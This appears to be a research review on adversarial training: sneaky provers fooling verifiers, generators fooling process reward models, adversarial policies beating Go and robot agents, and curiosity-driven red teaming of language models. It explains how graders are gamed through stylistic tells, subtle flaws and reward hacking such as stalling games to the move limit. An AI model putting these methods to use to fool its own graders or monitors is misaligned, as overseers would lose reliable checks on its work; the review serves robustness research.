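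*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes a grader that is continuously retrained against a generator. The generator rewrites correct steps and earns a point for each wrong step that the grader accepts. The grader trains on correct steps and on errors from current and past generators, so that it doesn't forget old errors. When other models used this grader to choose their steps, they solved 3.4 percentage points more problems on average than with the best earlier grader. That figure doesn't show how many kinds of error the generator produced.

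The generator's reward can also be wrong. A program decides whether a step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and operations with a reference solution. If the program mistakes an unusual but correct step for an error, the generator earns a point when the grader rightly accepts that step.

Bukharin and colleagues retrained their reward models from scratch with about 1,000 attacks added to the training data, then trained a new attacker. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeded. Ordinary policies could also train against the hardened model for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made those policies worse. The researchers suspect that the attacks were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them, but they didn't measure how varied the attacks were.

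## Do sneaky provers settle on a few kinds of error?

Retraining a reward model or judge on attacks should work best when the attacks cover its different flaws, but researchers have rarely checked how many kinds of attack they collected. Prover–verifier games are a good setting for checking this, because an answer key shows which solutions are wrong.

### The original game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game with small neural networks. The prover always argues for the same answer to a yes-or-no question, whether or not it is true, and the verifier tries to answer correctly. In one task, a 10-by-10 image contains either a red or a blue plus sign, and the prover argues for blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, so the prover sends it coordinates. If the plus is blue, the coordinates point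 to it. If it is red, they point to the patch that looks most like a blue plus, which a well-trained verifier rejects.

Anil and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on whether the verifier or the prover commits to a strategy first. If the verifier commits first and the prover then responds as well as it can, then at equilibrium the prover can convince the verifier of any true claim but no false one. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send uninformative messages.

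Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar result for solutions to math problems. In their proof, a prover is a fixed function that always gives the same solution to a given problem. As with Self-RedTeam, the guarantee depends on an attacker that can find any remaining weakness.

Anil and colleagues also warned that a verifier can score well without checking anything, by detecting a "tell", an irrelevant feature of the messages that goes with false claims. To test for this, they froze the verifier and trained the prover further, and they also optimized the messages directly. In the image task, the verifier still rejected almost every false claim, while a verifier trained with an always-helpful prover rejected none. They note that false proofs may still exist but be hard to find.

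### Helpful and sneaky roles

Kirchner and colleagues moved the game to language models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math. Their training runs in rounds, numbered from 0:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones to the same problem. In round 0, all the solutions come from the starting prover. In later rounds, solutions from earlier rounds' provers replace some of them. Each source supplies equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
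2. The prover also starts from its original weights. For each problem, its prompt assigns it a helpful or a sneaky role at random. The sneaky prompt asks for "a subtle flaw that changes the solution".
3. PPO trains the prover on the current verifier's scores, with a small KL penalty. The prover and the verifier train on different problems.
4. The prover's solutions join the data for the next verifier.

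Only the verifier's data carry over from one round to the next, which could help with variety. Tava's attackers kept their weights throughout, so a habit from an early update could persist. Here, each sneaky prover starts with the original model's range of errors and faces a verifier that has already seen earlier exploits. Even if every prover settled on one kind of error, the verifier's data could come to include several kinds over the rounds. A GAN's generator can return to old outputs, but this verifier would keep seeing old errors, which should make it harder for a prover to return to them. Still, each prover starts with the same preferences as the last, so it may well find an earlier error again if the verifier hasn't fully learned to reject it.

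In the main run, each round ended once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Stopping there may have limited how far the sneaky prover narrowed to a few kinds of error, since a small lead for one exploit keeps growing with more training.

### What the rewards favor

Kirchner and colleagues tried two rewards that depend on the prover's role. A solution fits the role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or if it is wrong and the prover is sneaky. Let $V$ be the verifier's score and $V'$ the score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. The signed relative convincingness reward is

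$$R_{\text{signed}} = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The correctness-gated convincingness reward is simpler:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the solution fits the role} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They also trained provers without roles, using $V$ alone as the reward. They call this "goodharting", after the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes it.

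Suppose a sneaky prover writes four solutions to a problem, with an average score of zero:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct and fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Wrong but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

With the gated reward, the prover gains from any wrong answer, even an unconvincing one, whereas the signed reward gives an unconvincing wrong answer less than a fairly convincing correct one. This fits what happened in training under the gated reward, where the sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slower to become convincing.

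The signed reward may also push harder toward a single kind of error. Suppose half of the sneaky prover's solutions to a problem contain a calculation slip that scores 2.0, and the other half contain a misreading that scores 1.8. The average is 1.9, so the slips get a reward of 0.1 and the misreadings get −1. The 0.2 gap in score becomes a 1.1 gap in reward, and the reward gap never falls below 1, whatever the mix. Under the gated reward, the gap stays at 0.2. Real scores would overlap, which would weaken this effect, and the most convincing kind of error may differ from problem to problem.

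### Telling the roles apart by style

Kirchner and colleagues come closest to measuring narrowing with a test of style. They trained a very small model, the discriminator, to tell whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky role, and repeated this every 400 training steps. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it correctly ranks a pair of random solutions, one from each role. The AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

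Under the gated reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that each role quickly developed its own style. If so, the verifier could predict correctness from style without checking any math, since most sneaky solutions were wrong and most helpful ones correct. This is the "tell" that Anil and colleagues had warned of. The verifier's progress was also uneven. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool it fell between rounds 1 and 3, and rose again only from round 5. The researchers caution that they may not have found the best settings for this reward.

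Under the signed reward, the AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round, when the sneaky solutions no longer had an obvious style.

Neither result shows how many kinds of error the sneaky prover made, because AUC measures how easily sneaky solutions can be distinguished from helpful ones, not how much they differ from one another. A prover that writes just like the helpful one but always gets the same division wrong could produce an AUC of 0.5, and one with five kinds of error and five styles could produce an AUC near 1, as long as the helpful prover used none of those styles.

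The verifier's size also affected the style. When it had only 0.01% of the prover's pretraining compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. One printed solution, to a problem about a father's age, opens with repeated sentences about defining "useful notations" and "useful concepts", then calculates that 3 times 5 is 190 and answers 385 dollars. The filler resembles the stock sentence that Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to write for a process reward model. But the repetition is within a single sample, so it doesn't show that the prover wrote the same filler for every problem. A verifier as large as the prover also led to degenerate solutions, and it didn't become more robust over the rounds.

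### Subtler flaws

The sneaky prover's flaws became harder to find over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of each wrong solution. The lowest-rated portion stayed very poor while the average rating rose, so the later solutions were mostly sound, with a flaw in one place. People given a minute per solution also judged the later solutions less accurately. That evidence is weaker, because the ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired or more practiced.

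The paper prints four wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. They are easy to check against the right answers:

| Problem | When | Main flaws | Prover's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on a third exam | Late in round 0 | Several false sums, such as 45 + 90 = 110 | 33 | 45 |
| Lemonade left after selling 60% | Early in round 1 | Speculation about the seller, with almost no math | No clear number | 48 |
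| Each roommate's share of the cost of paint | Late in round 3 | 1,150 ÷ 400 = 3.25 | $100 | $75 |
| Trees needed for a winter's firewood | Late in round 3 | November to February counted as 14 days, and 70 ÷ 75 = 16.67 | 17 | 8 |

The paint solution is subtle, because one false division causes the whole error. The firewood solution comes from the same stage of training and isn't subtle. Three of the four solutions contain a false calculation. The prover may have used this exploit often, or the researchers may just have chosen examples that contain it. The researchers also describe a solution that translates the words of a problem into the wrong equation, so false calculations weren't the only kind of error.

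Kirchner and colleagues describe the finished verifier as "trained on diverse adversarial examples", but they never measure the diversity. They report the provers' accuracy, the verifier's scores, the number of steps to an exploit, GPT-4's ratings, human judgments and the separation of the two roles, but not how many kinds of error the provers make. "Diverse" may simply refer to the mixture of solutions from different rounds, which could still repeat the same error many times.

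### New attackers against finished verifiers

The best indirect evidence comes from attacks on trained verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers with either only the sneaky role or no role, and counted the steps until each found an exploit. An attack by a sneaky prover counted as successful when 95% of its solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. A prover with no role was rewarded only for the verifier's score, and its attack counted as successful when its accuracy fell below 20%.

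| Reward in the verifier's training | Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Reward of the new attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1% | All three rewards | No exploit within 8,000 steps after round 0 |
| Signed | 0.1% | Signed, or score alone | Exploits found until round 4 |
| Score alone | 0.1% and 0.3% | Signed or gated | More robust "sometimes but not always" |

Attacks on verifiers trained with the signed reward generally took longer in later rounds, even when the attacker used a different reward. This is evidence of broader robustness, since a verifier that had learned only the quirks of the attackers it trained against shouldn't have improved against others.

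The results for verifiers trained on score-only provers are less encouraging. In later rounds, score-only training generally took longer to break them, but role-based attackers didn't always need more time. This may be because a score-only prover has no incentive to be wrong. Its errors are by-products of training for a high score, and they may differ from those of a prover rewarded for convincing mistakes.

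These tests measure how long an attacker takes to find its first exploit, not how many exploits remain. If a verifier learned to reject only the easiest error, the next attacker would take longer even if a dozen other errors still worked. The new attackers also started from the same model as the old ones, so they probably tried similar errors first. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks far from complete and suggest adding standard attacks from other research.

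### One problem, four errors

A simple problem shows why the kind of error matters. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. How many did it lend in total? Today's number is 3 × 42 = 126, so the total is 168. A sneaky prover can get this wrong in several ways:

| Error | Answer | What the verifier must do to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates 3 × 42 as 136 | 178 | Redo the multiplication |
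| Reads "three times as many" as "three more" | 87 | Compare the equation with the wording |
| Adds yesterday's books twice | 210 | Keep track of what each number stands for |
| Stops at today's number | 126 | Compare the result with the question |

Only the first solution contains a false calculation. A verifier that had learned to check only arithmetic would accept the other three. If a sneaky prover wrote a thousand solutions with multiplication errors, the verifier would get a lot of practice at checking arithmetic and none at reading the question. Its accuracy on those solutions could approach 100% even if it still missed other kinds of error.

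The last two errors come from real outputs in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), which includes several models' solutions to this problem. Before training, the sneaky model calculated 168, called it correct and then added yesterday's 42 books again to get 210. After eight rounds, it gave a short, tidy solution that stopped at 126.

### Separating the solver from the prover

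Kirchner and colleagues' training made their helpful prover's solutions easier to check, but the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. To avoid this, Kim and Lee first train a solver for correctness and then keep it fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, while in its sneaky role it is given the true answer and must write a convincing argument for a different one.

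This kept the system's accuracy at 56.9%, compared with the solver's 57.0%. Their version of the original game reached 22.3%. It stopped in round 4 because its sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. The experiment doesn't show whether the verifier had become robust or the sneaky prover had got stuck.

Because the sneaky translator knows the true answer, it doesn't have to solve the problem to avoid the right answer. But its reward may push it toward a few kinds of error even more strongly than the original signed reward does. Kim and Lee divide the centered scores by their standard deviation and give every below-average solution −2. If two of four wrong solutions contain one kind of error and two contain another, the solutions with the more convincing kind each earn about 1 and the others earn −2, even if the original scores were almost the same.

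The verifier's training data also favor recent errors. Each round gets twice the weight of the one before, so in round 8 about half of the data come from that round and only 1.6% from round 3. An error that the translator stopped making in round 3 would have almost disappeared from the data.

In the library problem, the sneaky translator may have ended up with a mistake that its starting model, Llama-2-7b-chat, makes naturally. The untrained solver, which started from the same model, had given the same wrong answer of 126 in an honest attempt. That would fit the idea that the starting model helps determine which exploit wins, although one problem is very weak evidence.

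In round 8, the faithful translator calculates today's 126 books, skips the addition and states the answer as 168. Its solution therefore has the same steps as the sneaky one and differs only in the final number. A verifier can't tell from the written steps which is right, so it has to do the missing addition itself or rely on some other cue. Kim and Lee report no measure of how varied the sneaky errors were, here or on other problems.

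### Critics trained on single wrong steps

Some newer systems specify the kinds of error the sneaky model should make. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a "sneaky generator" to turn one correct step of a solution into a wrong one, and a critic to detect the change. The generator first chooses one of five types: a logical error, a calculation error, a misunderstanding of the conditions, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach. It learned to do this from examples GPT-4 had written.

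Single steps have no answer key, so Chen and colleagues test each altered step by its effect. They have a language model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The change counts as a real error if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do. The generator earns +1 if the error is real and the critic misses it, and −1 otherwise. This test excludes any error that the solving model sometimes notices and corrects, so the critic may get little practice on those.

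The list of five types encourages variety at the start, but the reward doesn't require the generator to keep using them all. If calculation errors fooled the critic most often, training would favor them. The generator names its chosen type before writing each step, so Chen and colleagues could easily have counted how often it chose each type before and after training, but they don't report a count.

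Chen and colleagues do report the critic's performance on ProcessBench, a test set of reasoning steps labeled by people. Its average accuracy on correct and wrong steps rose from 70.8% to 77.7% after two rounds of training. For the second round, they matched the updated generator with the original critic, against which it won 32.5% of the time. When they instead used games between the updated generator and the updated critic, the second round lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The generator won only 13.2% of those games, and they suspect that the critic overfitted.

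Another test set, DeltaBench, contains longer reasoning from other models. The critic's average there rose from 54.9% to 60.5% because it recognized correct steps more often, up from 45.9% to 68.2%. But it caught fewer of the wrong steps, down from 64.0% to 52.8%. The critic may have become more willing to accept any step. It's also possible that the generator's errors were unlike those in long reasoning, so practice on them didn't help.

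The method is spreading to other tasks. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) alternates between training a model to generate made-up statements and training a model to detect them. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) has one model corrupt part of its own reasoning and then try to recover.

### An error that the generator may never have made

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows how a generator's errors changed on one probability problem, about a die whose odd numbers double after an odd roll and whose even numbers halve after an even roll. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 1,000, it misread the rule and doubled every number. After 3,000, it did each calculation correctly but took a plain average of two probabilities that needed different weights, which gave 1/4 instead of 2/9.

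These three kinds of error call for different checks. But they come from three points in training, so they don't show whether the generator could still make the first kind by the time it was making the third. Because the grader also trained on errors from past generators, it could have seen all three even if the generator never made more than one kind at a time.

The trained grader repeatedly missed errors in which a solver applied a theorem where its conditions don't hold. In one case, a solver used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms don't alternate one by one, and the grader accepted it. In another, the solver applied Jensen's inequality outside the range where the function is concave. The paper suggests that the generator had trouble producing such errors, perhaps because the model was too small.

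The rules for scoring the generator may also have contributed. An altered step's edit distance from the original, the share of characters or words changed, could be at most 0.35. Changing a number or an operation easily meets this limit, but bringing in a theorem that doesn't apply would often require rewriting most of the step. If so, the generator would have received no reward for the errors its grader most needed examples of, no matter how much randomness training had preserved.

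## Do adversarial policies in games find one weakness or many?

When a sneaky prover settles on one kind of error, it's hard to know how many other kinds would have fooled the verifier. This is easier to find out in games, because the rules determine who won and researchers can try a newly discovered exploit on an old opponent to see whether an earlier attacker missed it.

An adversarial policy is an agent trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. Researchers freeze the victim and have the attacker play against it repeatedly. Because the victim no longer changes, it becomes part of the attacker's environment, and the two-player game becomes a one-player problem. The attacker earns reward for winning, but nothing extra for playing well in general or for having a second way to win.

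### Winning by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained for at least 680 million time steps. The robots had learned through self-play, practicing against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million time steps, using PPO without an entropy bonus and giving a reward only at the end of each game.

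In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while an attacker trained to play the blocker won 86% without standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the exploit evidently depended on the runner seeing that position. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attackers knelt in the center of the ring instead.

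The researchers then retrained two versions of the runner, one against only the attacker and the other against the attacker in some games and the normal blocker in others. The attacker's win rate dropped to about 10% against both versions. But new attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first attacker had, using a different tactic of lying flat and tripping the runner.

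These new attackers also beat the original runner, so tripping was already available to the first attacker, which hadn't used it. Gleave and colleagues ran the original attack with five random seeds and kept the best attacker, but they don't compare the exploits the five runs found. Some of the other attackers might have learned tripping without any change to the runner.

### Two flaws in one Go program

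In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones never move, but a player can capture them by surrounding them. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo plays much better than any human.

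The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early. It claimed one corner and left some stones scattered through the area KataGo controlled. Human players would usually agree that such stones are lost, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, the area doesn't count for KataGo until it has captured those stones. When KataGo passed before capturing them, the attacker passed too and won on points.

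Wang and colleagues patched this flaw with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. They then trained a new attacker from random weights against the patched program. The new attacker found what they call the cyclic attack.

| | Pass attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against unpatched KataGo without search | 99.9% | 100% |
| Wins against patched KataGo without search | 0% | 100% |
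| Attacker's training, in days on one V100 graphics processor | 20 | 2,223 |
| Share of the compute used to train KataGo | 0.13% | 14% |

The cyclic attacker also won 97% of games against unpatched KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% when it used ten million, which can take more than an hour per move.

The first attacker probably ended up with the pass trick because it was easier to find. A difference in reward can't explain it, since both exploits won practically every game against the unpatched program without search. A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), reports that the second training run took 164 GPU-days to reach a version that could beat KataGo without search, about eight times as many as the entire pass attack took. Once an attacker wins nearly every game, it has almost nothing to gain by looking for another exploit.

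A stronger training opponent might have changed this. The pass attacker trained only against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched with just eight visits, the attacker won 15% of games with its usual search method and 88% with one that needed more computation but predicted KataGo's moves exactly.

### How a ring of stones fools KataGo

Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When an opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The cyclic attack exploits this in five steps:

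1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo could still save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it. A person who has played for a few months might find such a move, but KataGo plays elsewhere.
5. The attacker fills the ring's last liberty and removes all of its stones, which decides the game.

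For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and can't detect when that information has gone all the way around a ring. It would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the ring as safe.

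Amateurs beat the attacker at Go. But a Go expert on the research team learned the exploit from the attacker's game records and used it, without computer help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

The attacker used a different exploit before it settled on rings. The expert reviewed a sample of games from different stages of training and found no consistent strategy at first. After about 220 million training steps, the attacker was trapping large groups that were usually not rings, while leaving many of its own stones open to capture. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. After about 270 million steps, the attacker mostly used rings, and near the end it set traps further ahead of the capture, which made them harder for a search to detect. Throughout the run, Wang and colleagues switched to a stronger version of KataGo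 whenever the attacker won often enough. A single attacker can move from one exploit to another as its opponent improves, although this one kept few of its old attacks.

### New defenses, mostly the same attack

Tseng and colleagues studied three defenses:

- **Training on positions.** KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from positions taken from the cyclic attack. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
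- **Iterated training.** Tseng and colleagues alternated between defender and attacker for nine rounds. Each defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. In case this had caused the problem with rings, the researchers trained a new program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

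The defenses worked well against old attackers. Fresh training produced new ones that beat every defended program:

| Target | New attack | Attacker's starting point | Attacker's wins | Target's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | Early attacker, before it used rings | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with nearly the same interior every time | Later cyclic attacker | 65% | 4,096 |
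| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | Later cyclic attacker | 75% | 4,096 |
| Final iterated defender | Ring around a very small group | Previous round's attacker | 59% | 4,096 |
| Final iterated defender | Ring, with many of the attacker's stones open to capture | Early attacker, before it used rings | 81% | 512 |
| Final iterated defender | Ring, after several passes at the start | Original cyclic attacker | 91% | 512 |
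| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | Original cyclic attacker | 78% | 65,536 |

Six of the seven attacks are cyclic. The exception, the gift attack, exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's groups that had looked lost survives. The attack required 6% as much compute as KataGo's own training. The attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero after KataGo's developer added examples of it to the practice games.

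The gift flaw probably predates the defense, since KataGo's developer found that older versions of the program also misjudged such positions. The original cyclic attacker therefore evidently left at least one other weakness unused, although nobody has shown that the gift attack would have won as often against the version that attacker faced.

Even in Go, Tseng and colleagues had to fix how training games were scored. While training the gift attacker, they noticed that it was dragging out many games to the move limit, at which point the training program scored the unfinished board. They worried that it might learn to stall in positions that looked winning but would eventually lose. They began counting games that hit the limit as losses, and later penalized them more than ordinary losses. The share of such games fell from 59% to zero.

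After nine rounds of iterated training, the attackers still relied on rings. Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker when using 256 visits, and it could still beat the older ones. But every new attacker found another ring that worked. This complicates the idea, drawn from the co-training of language models, that a fast-learning defender keeps an attacker varied. Here the defenders learned much faster than the attackers, taking 282 GPU-days of training in total compared with the attackers' 5,114, yet the attackers changed only the details of their exploit and kept the general method.

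Starting points may be part of the reason. In the table, all five attackers that began from a cyclic attacker stayed cyclic. Of the two that began from the early version, one found the gift attack and the other found a ring attack that still resembled the early version's play. The targets also differed, so two runs aren't enough to tell how much the starting point mattered.

The vision transformer has the same weakness, so convolution is not a necessary cause of it. Even without further training, the original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network with both convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the cyclic attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. The paper leaves other attacks to future work, and the earlier defenses had also looked strong until someone trained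 a new attacker against them.

### One weakness to a person, many to the network

The cyclic attacks exploit one weakness in the sense that a Go player who has learned to watch out for rings can defend against all of them. But KataGo had to learn about each kind of ring separately. After it trained on the ring with the repeated interior, that attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, but the attack using the larger ring then won 75% of games.

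In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, KataGo's developer lists features that vary between rings, such as size, number of liberties and whether the group inside is alive. These features can combine in an enormous number of ways, and rings are so rare in self-play that the network gets little practice with any of them. He expects an attacker to find one or two of the resulting flaws "somewhat arbitrarily" and exploit them without discovering the rest.

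For a defender, it's more useful to count two attacks as exploiting one weakness if learning to resist one also protects against the other. By this count, the cyclic attacks exploit many weaknesses, and each attacker found only a few of them.

An attacker may not find the best exploit available. Two attackers began training against KataGo from the same starting point. The one with the repeated interior trained for another 1,098 GPU-days, mostly against 2023 versions, while the one with the larger ring trained for another 293 GPU-days against the 2024 version. When both played the December 2023 version with 65,536 visits, the larger-ring attacker won 35% of games and the repeated-interior attacker won 27%. Tseng and colleagues guess that the weaker attacker had happened on a narrow exploit that small changes could not easily improve. Neither attacker had trained against anything close to 65,536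 visits, so the difference may never have shown up in their training rewards.

They also suspect that KataGo's defensive training contributed to the repetition by leaving the attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit, so it had to repeat whatever still worked.

### Several attackers at once

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk or run while a different kind of attacker added disturbances to their motor commands. The robot and the attacker learned at the same time, and the attacker's reward was the negative of the robot's.

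The paper illustrates the problem with a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It then does well against this adversary but may fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south. With several adversaries, if the robot compensates for a north wind, one of the others can do better by making the wind blow from the south.

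To test this, the researchers paired robots with adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others. Robots trained with three adversaries, one drawn at random for each episode, held up in both cases. The runs with single adversaries must therefore have produced different disturbances, and each robot had learned to resist only those from its own adversary.

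The researchers also tested the robots with altered friction, which the adversaries couldn't produce directly. The table gives the average reward on these tests:

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Using three adversaries instead of one helped the Hopper a great deal, the Half-Cheetah somewhat and the Ant hardly at all. Beyond about three adversaries, the Hopper's results began to decline, perhaps because a fixed amount of training was split among more adversaries.

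Vinitsky and colleagues didn't reward the adversaries for differing from one another. They relied on random starting weights and random variation in training, and didn't measure how different the adversaries became. They say they have no convincing theoretical explanation for why using a population helps. A larger population may just be more likely to contain one strong adversary. If variety is the explanation, each adversary could still be as narrow as before, with all the variety coming from differences between them.

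### Is this collapse?

In some ways, game-playing attackers fit the definition of collapse better than language-model attackers do. They kept winning with one exploit, even though different exploits found by later attackers also worked against the same target. Tripping beat the original runner, and the cyclic attack beat the unpatched KataGo. Red teaming offers little evidence of this kind because researchers seldom try a new attacker's exploits on the old target.

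But these attackers had less variety to lose. A language model can already write many kinds of attack before reinforcement learning, which then makes most of them rare. The robot attackers and Wang and colleagues' Go attackers started from random weights, so they may never have had the exploits that are missing at the end of training. Attackers also need less variety in these games. Every ordinary game of Go starts from an empty board, and one plan can win them all, whereas a red-team attacker has to handle many harmful requests.

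Further training can also make an attacker worse at an exploit it has already learned. Wang and colleagues trained their cyclic attacker further against a version of KataGo that had learned to resist it. Its win rate against that version rose from zero to 47% at 4,096 visits, but its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97% to 56%. It still used rings, so it had kept the general method but lost some of its skill with the old variant.

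An attacker has no incentive to find a second exploit when its target is fixed, and several new exploits appeared after researchers changed the target. However, each also came from a new training run, often with a different starting point. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that defenses fail again when the attackers retrain and their number changes, which has the same ambiguity. To tell whether the changed target or the new run led to the new exploits, researchers would have to restart the attack many times against an unchanged target.

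*AED* (2025) comes closest to doing so, with attackers that control cars and try to make a self-driving policy crash. It distinguishes three types of failure: left, right and rear. Three runs with different seeds but the same reward typically found only one or two. Three runs with different rewards, each written by a language model to target one type, found all three or nearly all. Changing only the seed therefore missed some failures, at least with so few runs. But the targeted rewards relied on knowing the types in advance, and this method might do no better at finding a type that nobody had thought of.

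*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) searches for an agent's failures without training an attacker. Its method, MADRID, uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a collection of different situations in which the agent fails, not only the worst ones.

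## Which changes to training keep an attacker varied?

Each proposed cause of collapse suggests a remedy. If the objective causes the collapse, a different objective should keep the attacker varied. If common exploits get too much reinforcement, training can reward them less. If the attacker never finds the alternatives, it can start with more varied examples. Researchers have tried all three remedies, usually to get better attacks rather than to test an explanation, so most of their methods change several things at once.

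### Paying for new attacks

Hong and colleagues developed curiosity-driven red teaming, which adds two kinds of term to the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x|z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the attack. The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which gives more reward to attacks that the policy assigned low probability. The $B_i$ are novelty rewards. One is the negative of the attack's Self-BLEU overlap with all earlier attacks in the run, and the other is the negative of its embedding similarity to them.

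Novelty rewards make an exploit less valuable the more the attacker uses it, even if the target and grader never change. The attacker in the earlier example succeeds 99% of the time, using exploit A in 97.1% of its attempts and exploit B in 1.9%. Suppose each output earns a bonus of 0.5 times the share of attempts that produce something else. A then earns 1.01 and B earns 1.49, compared with an average of 1.02. A's logit falls at a rate of about 0.004 and B's rises at about 0.009, so the attacker starts using B more often.

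The weight of the bonus needs tuning, because a harmless prompt can be new too. With a weight of 3, an attacker that split its attempts evenly between two exploits would earn 2.5 for each attempt, but it would earn 3 for a new harmless prompt.

The attacker in the experiments was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, trained with PPO. In one task, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another copy of GPT-2 continued the text. Attackers trained with novelty rewards drew about as many toxic continuations as those trained without them, but their attacks varied far more in both wording and embeddings. Against two targets trained to follow instructions, a version of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Dolly, the attackers with novelty rewards also drew toxic replies more often, so the ordinary attackers had evidently missed attacks that worked.

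Hong and colleagues also tried rewarding variety in the target's replies, a method they credit to Casper and colleagues. The prompts stayed less varied, perhaps because the attacker can keep getting different replies from prompts it has already used.

Against LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model with safety training, the curious attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier labeled toxic. The four printed examples are unconvincing, because each reply politely corrects a question that the chatbot treats as mistaken. One explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gives it a 94% probability of being toxic. At least in these examples, the attacker seems to have found several questions that exploit the same error in the classifier.

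The diversity figures cover every attack written during training, not just those from the finished attacker. An attacker that used one exploit at a time, and switched when that exploit was no longer novel, could therefore score well. A high score is good enough for someone collecting test cases, but it doesn't show that the policy is varied at any given point in training.

### Why more randomness was not enough

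Hong and colleagues tested simpler changes on the film-review task. A stronger KL penalty made the attacks more varied but less successful, and no setting matched the novelty rewards on both variety and success. A policy that must stay close to its starting model can't become much better at attacking than that model. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes the next-token probabilities more even, helped only a little. The entropy bonus on its own slightly increased embedding diversity and success but left Self-BLEU unchanged.

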